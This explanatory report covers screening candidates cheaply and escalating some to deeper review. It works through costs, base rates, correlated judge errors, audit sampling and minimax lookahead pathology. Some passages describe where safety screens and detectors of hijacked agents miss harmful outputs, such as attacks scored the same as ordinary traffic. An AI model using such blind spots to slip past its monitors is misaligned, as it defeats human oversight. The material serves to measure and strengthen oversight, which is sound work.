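# Screening many candidates cheaply and reviewing a few closely when the evaluator makes mistakes

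## What a review schedule decides, and how evaluator errors affect it

A review schedule is a rule for spending a limited evaluation budget on a large set of candidates. The candidates may be answers from a language model, moves in a chess position, requests to a web server or patients in a screening programme. A cheap evaluator, which is fast and inexpensive, scores all or most of them. A deep evaluator, which is slower, costlier and usually more accurate, examines a few. The schedule determines which candidate to examine next, which evaluator to use and when to stop. Escalating a candidate means sending it from the cheap evaluator to the deep one.

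The arrangement goes by different names in different fields. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak verification, such as checking whether a language model's repeated answers agree, from strong verification, such as having a person inspect the answer. Depending on the weak score, the system accepts the answer, rejects it, or calls the strong verifier. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) pairs a reward model, which scores the quality of each response, with a check that takes more resources, such as running a program against hidden tests. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) scores every conversation, and the uncertain ones go to a classifier that uses more compute.

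### Value, score and error

A candidate's true value is a fact about it, such as whether an answer is correct or an output is harmful. Its score is the number an evaluator returns. A schedule can use only the scores. Kiyani and colleagues and Dughmi and colleagues both treat the deep evaluator's verdict as the truth, which simplifies the mathematics. But human reviewers and large models also make mistakes, so a practical schedule needs an error rate for each evaluator.

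Averaging repeated evaluations reduces an evaluator's random errors but not its consistent ones. A score can be written as s = v + b + e, where v is the true value, b is an error that recurs whenever the same evaluator scores the same candidate, and e is a random error drawn independently each time, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of n evaluations then has variance σ²/n around v + b. For example, averaging helps with a judge model that gives an essay 6 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next, but not with one that marks down every essay with an unusual structure.

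Two different evaluators can also make the same error, and this report uses "shared error" for that case as well as for the recurring b. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation was higher among individually accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one, so it is unclear whether taking the deep evaluator from another company would reduce shared error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper decision model, even at high effort, so escalating to the more expensive judge gained little.

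A false accept is a bad candidate that passes, and a false reject is a good candidate that the process discards or blocks. Kiyani and colleagues define the false-accept rate as the share of bad candidates accepted without a deep check, and the false-reject rate as the share of good candidates discarded without one. In medical papers, sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. In a screen that flags harmful outputs, the false-accept rate is therefore one minus the sensitivity.

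### Two aims that need different schedules

Sometimes the aim is to find a single good candidate. A programmer who wants one working solution does not care how many working solutions the process throws away on the way there, because the generator can produce more. Dughmi and colleagues formalise this as a search that stops at the first candidate to pass the verifier, and they charge for every draw and every check. For a rule that verifies only the candidates above some score, the expected cost is

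(cost of a draw + q × cost of a check) / s,

where q is the share of candidates that clear the score and s is the share that clear it and are also good.

False rejects matter little here, as a hypothetical example shows. If drawing a candidate takes 1 unit of effort, checking one takes 100, and 10% of candidates are good, then checking every candidate takes 101/0.1, or 1,010 units per success. A lenient score that keeps 90% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad reduces this to 311 units. A harsh score that keeps only 50% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad reduces it to 138, less than half the effort under the lenient score, even though it rejects five times as many good candidates. This result depends on a supply of fresh candidates and a verifier that does not pass bad ones, both of which Dughmi and colleagues assume.

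The other aim is to let no bad candidate through. Stopping one harmful output does not make up for letting another reach a user. Under this aim, a first stage that forwards too few candidates can make the whole system fail. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of triage for web attacks, tested several first stages in front of a fast model named Jev. Each was cheaper to run than Jev and forwarded the 20% of traffic it ranked highest. Jev alone escalated 99% of one attack family absent from the training data. That figure fell to 79% when the first stage was ModernBERT, a small language model, and to 19% when it was an n-gram model, which works from short runs of text.

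Hand-written rules did much better as a first stage on the held-out families, and the combined system escalated at least 89% of each family. On a separate collection of recent exploits, the combined system escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone, and only 29% of the authentication bypasses. The rules gave 80% of those bypasses a score of zero, the same score they gave most ordinary traffic, so the ranking could not separate them from that traffic.

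Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty at Google in *WebOverlay*, which covers a harmless subject, the cookie banners and pop-ups that cover web pages. Their lightweight pre-filters ranked the covered pages poorly, and a two-stage system saved work only by discarding pages it should have kept. They recommend running their main model on every page for crawls that have to meet an audit standard.

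### A running example

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. An initial screen uses 1 unit of resources per output and flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. Deep review uses 100 units per output and catches 95% of the harmful outputs it receives. Assume for now that the two evaluators' errors are independent.

The screen flags 90 harmful outputs and 495 harmless ones, so 585 go to deep review, and 15.4% of those are harmful. The screen uses 10,000 units and the reviews use 58,500. The total of 68,500 is about 7% of the 1,000,000 units that deep review of every output would need. The two-stage schedule catches 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 harmful outputs on average, which is 90% of the 95 that reviewing everything would catch.

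| Schedule | Cost (units) | Harmful caught | Harmful passed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything the screen flags | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Screen, then deep review of the flagged outputs | 68,500 | 85.5 | 14.5 | at most 495 |
| Deep review of everything | 1,000,000 | 95 | 5 | depends on deep review's false flags |
| Block the flagged outputs, deep review of the rest | 951,500 | 99.5 | 0.5 | at least 495 |

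The second row of the table catches fewer harmful outputs than the first, although it uses almost seven times as many units. Deep review never receives the 10 harmful outputs that the screen missed, and it wrongly clears another 4.5 of the 90 it does receive. Even a flawless reviewer would catch only those 90. The extra 58,500 units go toward clearing the 495 harmless outputs that the screen flagged. Cancer screening data show the same tradeoff. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* reports that a second test on the people who tested positive raised specificity from 91.0% to 99.3% and lowered sensitivity from 49.9% to 39.9%.

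Recovering the missed 10 means reviewing the 9,415 outputs that the screen did not flag, as in the last row. That takes 941,500 units for 9.5 more catches, or about 99,000 units each, compared with about 800 per catch under the two-stage schedule. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss causes, and a team looking for one good candidate would not consider it.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the general formulas for medical tests. When a second test follows only a positive first one, the sensitivities multiply, which here gives 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The order of the tests changes only the expected cost. Running deep review before the screen would catch the same 85.5 outputs for a little over 1,000,000 units. When the second test follows a negative first one and either positive is enough, the miss rates multiply, so the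 combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995.

These products assume that errors are independent, but Böttcher and Felder note that test results may be correlated in practice. Correlation would do the most damage to a schedule that relies on deep review to correct the screen's misses. Suppose deep review would miss 5 of the 100 harmful outputs if it saw them all. The two-stage schedule catches 90 if those 5 are all among the 10 that the screen missed, and 85 if none of them are, so overlap makes little difference there and, if anything, helps. For the schedule that reviews the unflagged outputs, complete overlap cuts the catch from 99.5 to 95, because the 941,500 units then recover 5 harmful outputs instead of the 9.5 expected under independence.

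The share of flagged outputs that are really harmful, which statisticians call precision, depends heavily on the base rate. With base rate p, detection rate r and false-flag rate f, it is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

At a base rate of 10%, two-thirds of the candidates the same screen sends to deep review would be harmful. At 0.1%, the harmful share would fall to 1.8%, but the number sent would fall only from 585 to about 509, because most of the 585 were harmless. Ignoring how the harmful share depends on the base rate is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work.

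Published detectors can raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen non-attack 87.9% of the time. When 2% of cases are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of cases are attacks, one alert in 250 is true. The detectors in that study also flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so the 5% false-flag rate in the example would hold only for a particular mix of difficult and ordinary harmless outputs.

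Test sets with a large share of harmful material hide how low precision can be when harm is rare. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, compares a test set that is 43.7% harmful with earlier results on real user traffic, where a few percent was harmful. On that traffic, three classifiers had precision of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7%. *Baszta* warns that system rankings on one kind of data do not carry over to the other. Studies can correct for this by reporting precision at several assumed base rates, as *SITO* (2026) does at 1%, 5% and 10% for a commercial text-safety service.

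False flags also account for most of the units used. Clearing the 495 harmless outputs takes 49,500 units, nearly five times as many as the screen itself. *Escalate or Close* gives a rule of thumb that if a share b of harmless traffic goes to the slow stage, that stage uses more units than the fast one once a slow examination uses more than 1/b times as many as a fast one. Here 1/b is 20, and a deep review uses 100 times as many units as a screening. A screen that used no units but made the same errors would save 10,000 units, while halving the current screen's false flags would save 24,750.

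### Game search as the earliest case in AI

A game tree shows how a two-player game can continue. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. The number of branches at a position is its branching factor, which *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) puts at about 30 for chess. A leaf is a position where a line ends, either because the game is over or because the program looks no further. A static evaluation scores a leaf from its visible features alone. Shannon's illustrative formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth for each available move. Minimax carries leaf scores back to the root by taking the lowest score where the opponent moves, since the opponent will choose it, and the highest where the player moves. In Shannon's small example,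 White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores after White's moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

Chess is the oldest case of the review problem to be worked out in detail within artificial intelligence, and *Computer Chess and Search* credits Shannon's paper with providing the basis for most early chess programs. (The arithmetic of forecast errors is older; Böttcher and Felder trace it to Peirce's 1884 treatment of tornado predictions.) Shannon had a quick evaluator that he knew was crude, and no machine could finish a full search of some 10^120 variations. He therefore proposed screening moves to choose which to examine more deeply, and warned that the screen should not drop moves that merely look bad at first sight, such as one that offers up a piece. A strong sacrifice dropped at that stage can't be recovered later, just like the 10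 harmful outputs above. *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) calls the underlying mistake, scoring a lost position at least as high as a won one, a heuristic flaw. In games, the deeper review usually applies the same static evaluation further down the tree, so its errors are carried back up with the scores. According to *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013), for a large class of game trees, searching deeper without reaching the end of the game makes decisions increasingly random, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

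## Measure how each evaluator errs

The arithmetic for the two-stage schedule relied on assumptions about the base rate, each evaluator's errors, and the independence of those errors. To replace these assumptions with measurements, a team can draw a sample of candidates, establish the true value of each as reliably as it can, and run both evaluators on all of them, more than once if the scores vary between runs. The team can then estimate each evaluator's false accepts and false rejects, its calibration, the split between random and shared error, and how often both evaluators miss the same candidates.

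### Labelling a sample

The sample should be drawn at random from the candidates that the schedule will handle, and the labellers should not see the evaluators' scores, which could sway them. The uncertainty in the false-accept rate depends on the number of bad candidates in the sample, not on the sample's total size. When 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 includes about 10 harmful ones. If a screen catches 9 of those 10, its estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%.

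Adding known harmful outputs to the sample narrows that interval without biasing the estimate, as long as they resemble the harmful outputs in real traffic. But it distorts anything that depends on the base rate, including calibration. To check calibration, a team groups the candidates into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that turned out good. Suppose half of the outputs in an enriched sample are harmful, and half of those in one band are too. The band has the same rate of harmful outputs as the whole sample, so in traffic with a 1% base rate, only 1% of the band would be harmful. The team has to weight the sample back to the real base rate before comparing.

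A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error an evaluator makes. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), models graded answers to health questions against a list of criteria. On the harder questions, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy, 78% and 76%. But Qwen3 235B recognised 87% of the criteria that an answer met, compared with 70% for Grok 4.20, and also gave credit more often for criteria that the answer did not meet.

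The "true" values in such comparisons often come from another model. Plesner and colleagues first compared 52 models with labels from Claude Opus 4.6 and found agreement ranging from 50.9% to 95.5%. The highest figure came from Opus itself in a cheaper setting, grading up to three criteria at once with little reasoning. They later used three reference models, Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which all agreed on only 81.5% of 454 criteria. Some of the disagreement between a cheap grader and any one of these models therefore probably comes from errors in the reference.

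Using the deep evaluator's labels to measure the cheap evaluator's errors is especially risky when the two make some of the same mistakes. Every shared mistake would count as a correct verdict, making the cheap evaluator look better than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. At least part of the sample needs labels from another source, such as experts, hidden tests or real outcomes.

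### Separating random error from shared error

How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error is random. Let s² be the variance of the error in a single evaluation, taken across candidates, and let r be the correlation between the errors of two evaluations of the same candidate. The average of n evaluations then has an error variance of

(1/n²) × [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

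The n·s² in the brackets comes from the variances of the n errors, and the other term comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of errors, each with covariance r·s². If an error consists of a recurring part and a random part, r is the recurring part's share of the variance. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of s².

| Evaluations averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
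|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With r = 0.5, four evaluations cost four times as much as one but reduce the variance only to 0.625 of its original value. The typical size of an error, the square root of the variance, falls by 21%. More repeats can't reduce the variance below half its original value.

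To estimate r, the share of the error variance that recurs, a team needs trusted scores as well as repeated ones, because repeating a score doesn't reveal an error that is the same every time. Suppose a judge scores essays out of 10. Its errors, measured against trusted scores, have a variance of 4, and its repeated scores of the same essay have a variance of 1. The recurring part accounts for the other 3, so r is 0.75, and averaging four scores per essay reduces the error variance only from 4 to 3.25.

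Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. In the comparison by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3.5 122B was more consistent across repeated gradings than Kimi K2 thinking (92.0% against 80.9%) but agreed less often with the reference labels (82.2% against 89.1%).

If an evaluator marks every candidate down by the same amount, the error is easy to correct, because the ranking does not change and the team can lower the threshold to compensate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev and all three of the main language-model judges gave lower ratings on average than human raters on six of seven panels with graded scales. A team can estimate such an offset from a labelled sample and subtract it, but this does not remove errors tied to particular candidates.

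The same formula applies to a panel of different judges, with r as the average correlation between their errors. A panel of n judges carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured r for ten judges (five small open-weight models with two prompts each) on 1,133 pairs of responses where the better one was known. The average correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

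Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher correlation, 0.391, among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and by the formula, adding more similar judges could raise that to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges predicted about 94%. Human annotators also disagreed on some items, so not every shared error is a clear mistake. But Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the shortfall in the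 main analysis and up to about a third in others.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested three more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate on a set of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but adding judges with less correlated errors helps only if they are accurate enough. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%), because the weaker judges made more errors. On a second set, about safety preferences, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

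Ten judges voting on 100 items produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations, because votes on the same item are correlated. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two sets of responses on repeated samples of 100 items, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that used one observation per item. Confidence intervals for error rates therefore need to be based on the number of items.

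### Checking whether both evaluators miss the same candidates

Predicting how two evaluators perform together requires knowing how often they miss the same outputs, as well as each one's error rate. Suppose a labelled sample contains 400 harmful outputs, of which the screening evaluator misses 40 and the deep evaluator misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 2 of the same outputs, but suppose they miss 12. The deep evaluator's overall miss rate is 5%, but it misses 30% of the outputs that the screening evaluator missed (12 of 40) and only 2.2% of those it caught (8 of 360). A schedule should therefore assume a 30% miss rate if it uses deep review to recover the screen's misses, and 2.2% if it sends only flagged outputs to deep review.

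*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often evaluators shared errors on 5,003 judgments with human labels. Jev, the cheaper model, is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

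The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. Yet sending them the classifiers' uncertain verdicts raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers. Part of the overlap in errors may come from the labels, since human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that none of the models knew. If so, the measured overlap would be smaller with better labels, but a team can't assume this explains all of it.

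### Auditing the candidates that pass

Once a schedule is running, deep review produces new labels without extra work, but only for the outputs that the screen flagged. A catch rate calculated from these labels alone is too high, a problem known as verification bias. In the running example, the screen catches 90 of 100 harmful outputs. Even if deep review were perfect, the only harmful outputs with labels would be the 90 that the screen flagged, so the screen would appear to catch 100%. If user complaints revealed 2 of the 10 misses, the apparent catch rate would be 90 out of 92, or 98%. The labels do correctly estimate the harmful share of the flagged outputs.

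A team can address this by reviewing a random sample of the outputs that passed. Suppose it reviews 1,000 of the 9,415 passed outputs and finds 1 harmful one. Scaling up, it would estimate about 9 missed outputs and a catch rate of 91%, close to the true 90%. But because the estimate is based on a single harmful output, the 95% interval for the number missed runs from less than 1 to about 52, which allows any catch rate from 63% to 99.7%. The audit also takes 100,000 units, more than the 68,500 for the whole two-stage schedule.

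Spreading the audit over time makes it manageable. Reviewing 100 passed outputs from each of 100 similar batches uses 10,000 units per batch and gives 10,000 reviews in total. If reviewers find 10 harmful outputs, the interval for the catch rate narrows to between 84% and 95%. This works only if the traffic and the screen stay much the same and the reviewers recognize the harmful outputs they review, which is doubtful for human reviewers when such outputs are rare.

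A team can review some passed outputs more often than others, such as those that scored just below the flagging threshold, as long as every passed output has some chance of selection. Each harmful output found then counts as one divided by its chance of selection, so one from a group reviewed at 50% stands for 2 outputs, and one from a group reviewed at 5% stands for 20. Reviewing only the borderline outputs would have missed all the authentication bypasses that scored zero in *Escalate or Close*.

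An evaluator that misses nothing in a test may still have a nonzero miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all of n independent harmful items is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on m of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. With no misses in 30 harmful items, the miss rate could still be almost 10%, and with none in 300 it could be 1%. Plesner and colleagues asked two human experts to check 50 of Opus's verdicts, and neither found an error. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

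The n in the rule is the number of harmful items, not the number of outputs tested. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 300 harmful items takes about 30,000 random outputs. An audit of passed outputs instead bounds the share of them that are harmful. If an audit of 1,000 passed outputs finds nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of all passed outputs could still be harmful. In the running example, that is 28 of the 9,415 passed outputs, which would mean a catch rate as low as 76%.

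The items also have to be independent. Suppose that 300 test attacks consist of ten versions each of 30 originals, and that the evaluator's misses on any two versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The formula used for panels of judges then gives an effective sample size of about 55 independent attacks, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 5.5%.

### Measuring again when the generator or the task changes

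An evaluator's error rates can vary. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models both to solve problems and to check solutions. The problems all had known answers and covered mathematics (2,347), general knowledge (1,196) and natural-language reasoning (901). The checkers judged eight solutions from each solver to each problem, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the known answer.

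Checkers accepted correct solutions more often when the problem was easier, but difficulty had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. That depended on which model wrote the solution. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared them on problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so the gap does not simply reflect stronger models failing on harder problems.

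Checkers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions came with this kind of mistake in the checker's reasoning. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong solvers, when they are wrong, build a coherent argument on an early mistake.

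The rates for Qwen2.5-72B show how upgrading the generator could remove most of the benefit of a check. In a hypothetical case, the weaker generator is right half the time and the stronger one 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of the weaker generator's correct solutions and 95% of the stronger one's. Keeping only the accepted solutions reduces the share that are wrong from 50% to 26% for the weaker generator, but only from 20% to 18% for the stronger one.

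A more capable checker does not always make fewer errors. In mathematics, checking accuracy on hard problems levelled off at about 65% as the checkers became more capable. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, very hard problems, or solutions from strong generators. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks all have definite answers, so these rates may not apply to current models or to safety judgments. But a team that replaces its generator has good reason to measure the checker's errors again on a labelled sample of the new generator's outputs, and to report error rates separately for easy and hard cases.

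An evaluator can also accurately estimate the wrong quantity. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied software agents that had failed at a task. A repair changes one action in the failed run, and the agent continues from there. The best repair is the one that most increases that particular agent's chance of success, so they evaluated each candidate repair by letting the agent continue many times and recording how often it succeeded.

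Their main experiment used 60 failures of the model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Selecting repairs using five runs per candidate by the 7B agent raised its success rate by 82 percentage points. Using five runs per candidate by the larger Qwen2.5-14B raised it by 57 points. Using twenty runs by the 14B model raised it by 63 points, no more than using a single run by the 7B agent. More runs reduce the random error in the 14B model's scores, but the repairs that help a 14B model still differ from those that help a 7B model. When the best-scoring repair differed between the two models, Liao and Liang ran both models again with both repairs, and on average each model still did better with the repair selected from its own runs.

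They also tested two ways of screening repairs before the 7B agent tried them out, each keeping one candidate at each of three points in the failed run. A screen based on a planning program kept the 7B agent's best repair in 81% of failures, while a screen based on the first proposal of a language model, Qwen3.8-flash, kept it in 22%. With five runs for each remaining candidate, the success rate was 4 percentage points lower with the planner screen than when every candidate was tested, and 55 percentage points lower with the language-model screen.

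The 22% is more likely due to missing information than to a mismatch between the language model and the 7B agent, because the planner does not carry out the repairs either. The planner could see the full state of the simulation, including what was inside closed containers, while the language model had only the log of the failed run. Even privileged information does not guarantee a good screen. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the action computed from hidden information was the best repair in only 29% of the 7B agent's failures, and the resulting screen did no better than the language model's first proposal. When a search keeps one winner, it is therefore worth measuring directly how often the best candidate survives the screen, in the setting where the screen will run.

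### Where noisy scores did little harm

Evaluator errors do little harm when the candidates hardly differ. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Liao and Liang found that selecting repairs with the agent's own runs was only 10 percentage points better than selecting at random. Using another model's runs instead lowered performance by 3 points, compared with 25 in ALFWorld.

Training can also tolerate many grading errors. Plesner and colleagues chose 12 of their 52 graders and used each to provide rewards for training small language models. The three reference models then scored the results. On the hard health questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 before training. It reached 0.34 with either Gemma 4 31B (85% accurate) or Gemma 4 26B (79% accurate) as the grader, and 0.29 with Qwen3 Next 80B (65% accurate). Across health, finance and legal tasks, models trained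 with Gemma 4 26B scored on average within about 1 point out of 100 of those trained with the best grader, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference models.

The training method may explain part of this tolerance. It generates eight answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the other seven, so marking all eight down equally doesn't change what the model learns. Training also combines a very large number of grades, so random errors can cancel out. A safety screen has neither advantage, because it acts on each output separately and every false accept goes through.

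These results have limits. Plesner and colleagues picked out Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, did not repeat their runs with controlled random seeds, and did not train any model with the expensive reference graders. Some graders also made models worse. After training with LFM2 24B, which was 52% accurate, the smallest model did worse than before, and its answers shrank to about one token. Qwen3 8B was 77% accurate, better than several graders that worked well, yet every model trained with it on the hard health questions ended up below its starting score. The cause is unknown. A short trial run of training might have revealed the problem, which was not apparent from the grader's accuracy.

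## Decide whether a deeper evaluation will reduce the error

A deeper evaluation is not always more accurate than a quick one. Dana Nau (1979) and Don Beal (1980) independently found mathematical models of game search in which searching deeper makes decisions worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. In the 1970s almost everyone who wrote game-playing programs believed that deeper search improved decisions, and the results of chess programs supported that belief.

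*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) studies regular trees in which every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones, and evaluators whose errors at different positions are independent. For almost every such evaluator, and for all but a limited number of combinations of m and n, the chance of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, which is the same as picking moves at random. With one correct and one wrong move, all five evaluators that Nau plotted approached 50%. This happens because minimax increasingly gives every move the same value, so the program has to choose at random. The effect disappears once the search reaches the end of the game, where the results are certain.

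### Beal's model

Beal, in *An Analysis of Minimax* (1980), examined how reliable the backed-up value of a position is. His model has five assumptions:

1. Every position has the same number of moves, b.
2. Every position is either won or lost for the player to move.
3. The share of lost positions, k, is the same at every level of the tree.
4. The true values of positions at the same level are independent.
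5. The static evaluation mislabels each leaf with the same probability, whether the leaf is won or lost, and its errors are independent.

A position is lost only if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. If each position has b moves, the share of lost positions, k, can therefore stay constant only if k = (1 − k)^b. With two moves per position, k is about 0.382.

Let x be the probability that the search labels a lost position as won, and y the probability that it labels a won position as lost. One level higher, these become

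x′ = 1 − (1 − y)^b

y′ = [((1 − k)(1 − y) + kx)^b − ((1 − k)(1 − y))^b] / (1 − k).

In a lost position, every move leads to a win for the opponent, so mislabelling any one of these wins makes the position look won. A won position looks lost only if all b moves appear to lead to wins for the opponent. The first term in the brackets is the probability that all b moves appear this way, and the second removes the cases in which the position really is lost. The overall error rate is kx + (1 − k)y.

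The table starts from a leaf error of 10% with two moves per position. Its last column, 1 − (x + y)/2, is the chance that the program picks a winning move over a losing one if it searches each resulting position to the given depth and breaks ties at random.

| Search depth | Lost positions labelled won | Won positions labelled lost | Overall error | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
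| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 81.0% |

Beal found that four levels of search almost double the error rate. He had hoped to show the opposite, and *Search versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, quotes him calling the result "disappointing".

### Where the extra error comes from

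In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) traced the harm to one kind of position. They considered a search one move deep with two possible moves, in which the evaluator mislabels each resulting position with probability e. The last column of the table adds the frequency of each case in Beal's model.

| True situation of the player to move | Error after searching one move | With e = 10% | Share of positions |
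|---|---|---|---|
| Both moves win | e² | 1% | 14.6% |
| Only the first move wins | e(1 − e) | 9% | 23.6% |
| Only the second move wins | e(1 − e) | 9% | 23.6% |
| Both moves lose | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% | 38.2% |

When both moves win, the search mislabels the position only if the evaluator mislabels both moves. When one move wins, the position looks lost only if the evaluator mislabels the winning move and correctly labels the losing one. If it mislabels both, the position gets the right label, but the program plays the losing move. When both moves lose, a single mistake makes the position look won. Searching therefore has a lower error rate than the static evaluation's 10% when at least one move wins, and a higher one when both lose. The average error, weighted by each case's share, is 11.7%, as in Beal's model.

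More moves make the last case worse, because with b moves the error becomes 1 − (1 − e)^b. At Shannon's figure of about 30 moves per chess position, an error rate e of 10% would make 96% of lost positions look won after one move of search.

Wilson and colleagues argue that every interesting game contains positions where all moves lose, since otherwise one player could never be beaten. This shows that searching one move ahead increases the error at some positions in any such game, but not overall. The effect of search also depends on the positions further down. Suppose both moves lose because each leaves the opponent with two winning replies. After a search of two moves, the error for each of the opponent's positions is e², or 1%, and the error for the original position is 1 − (1 − 0.01)², or about 2%. Searching two moves ahead is therefore much more accurate than not searching, even though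 searching one move ahead is less accurate.

### Keeping the shallow verdict where it is more reliable

Wilson and colleagues used this analysis to design a search they call error-minimizing minimax. At each position, it keeps either the static evaluation or the result of searching further, whichever has the lower estimated error.

The search's error comes from errors in evaluating the positions below. If every move appears to lose, the search is wrong when at least one move actually wins. If at least one move appears to win, the search is wrong when every move actually loses. In both cases, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities for the individual moves as if the errors were independent.

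In the worked example, Player 1 has two moves, Player 2 has two replies to each, and the evaluator has a 10% error rate at every position. After the first move, both replies appear to leave Player 1 winning. Search and static evaluation agree on this, but search has a 19% chance of error and static evaluation has 10%, so the algorithm keeps the static evaluation. After the second move, one reply appears to win for Player 2. The search error there is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the algorithm keeps the search result. Player 1 therefore appears to win by playing the first move. That conclusion is wrong only if the first verdict is wrong and the second is right, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would use the 19% instead, giving 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.29%. Most of the improvement over minimax comes from avoiding errors that search would add, since static evaluation of the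 starting position would have had an error of only 10% without any search.

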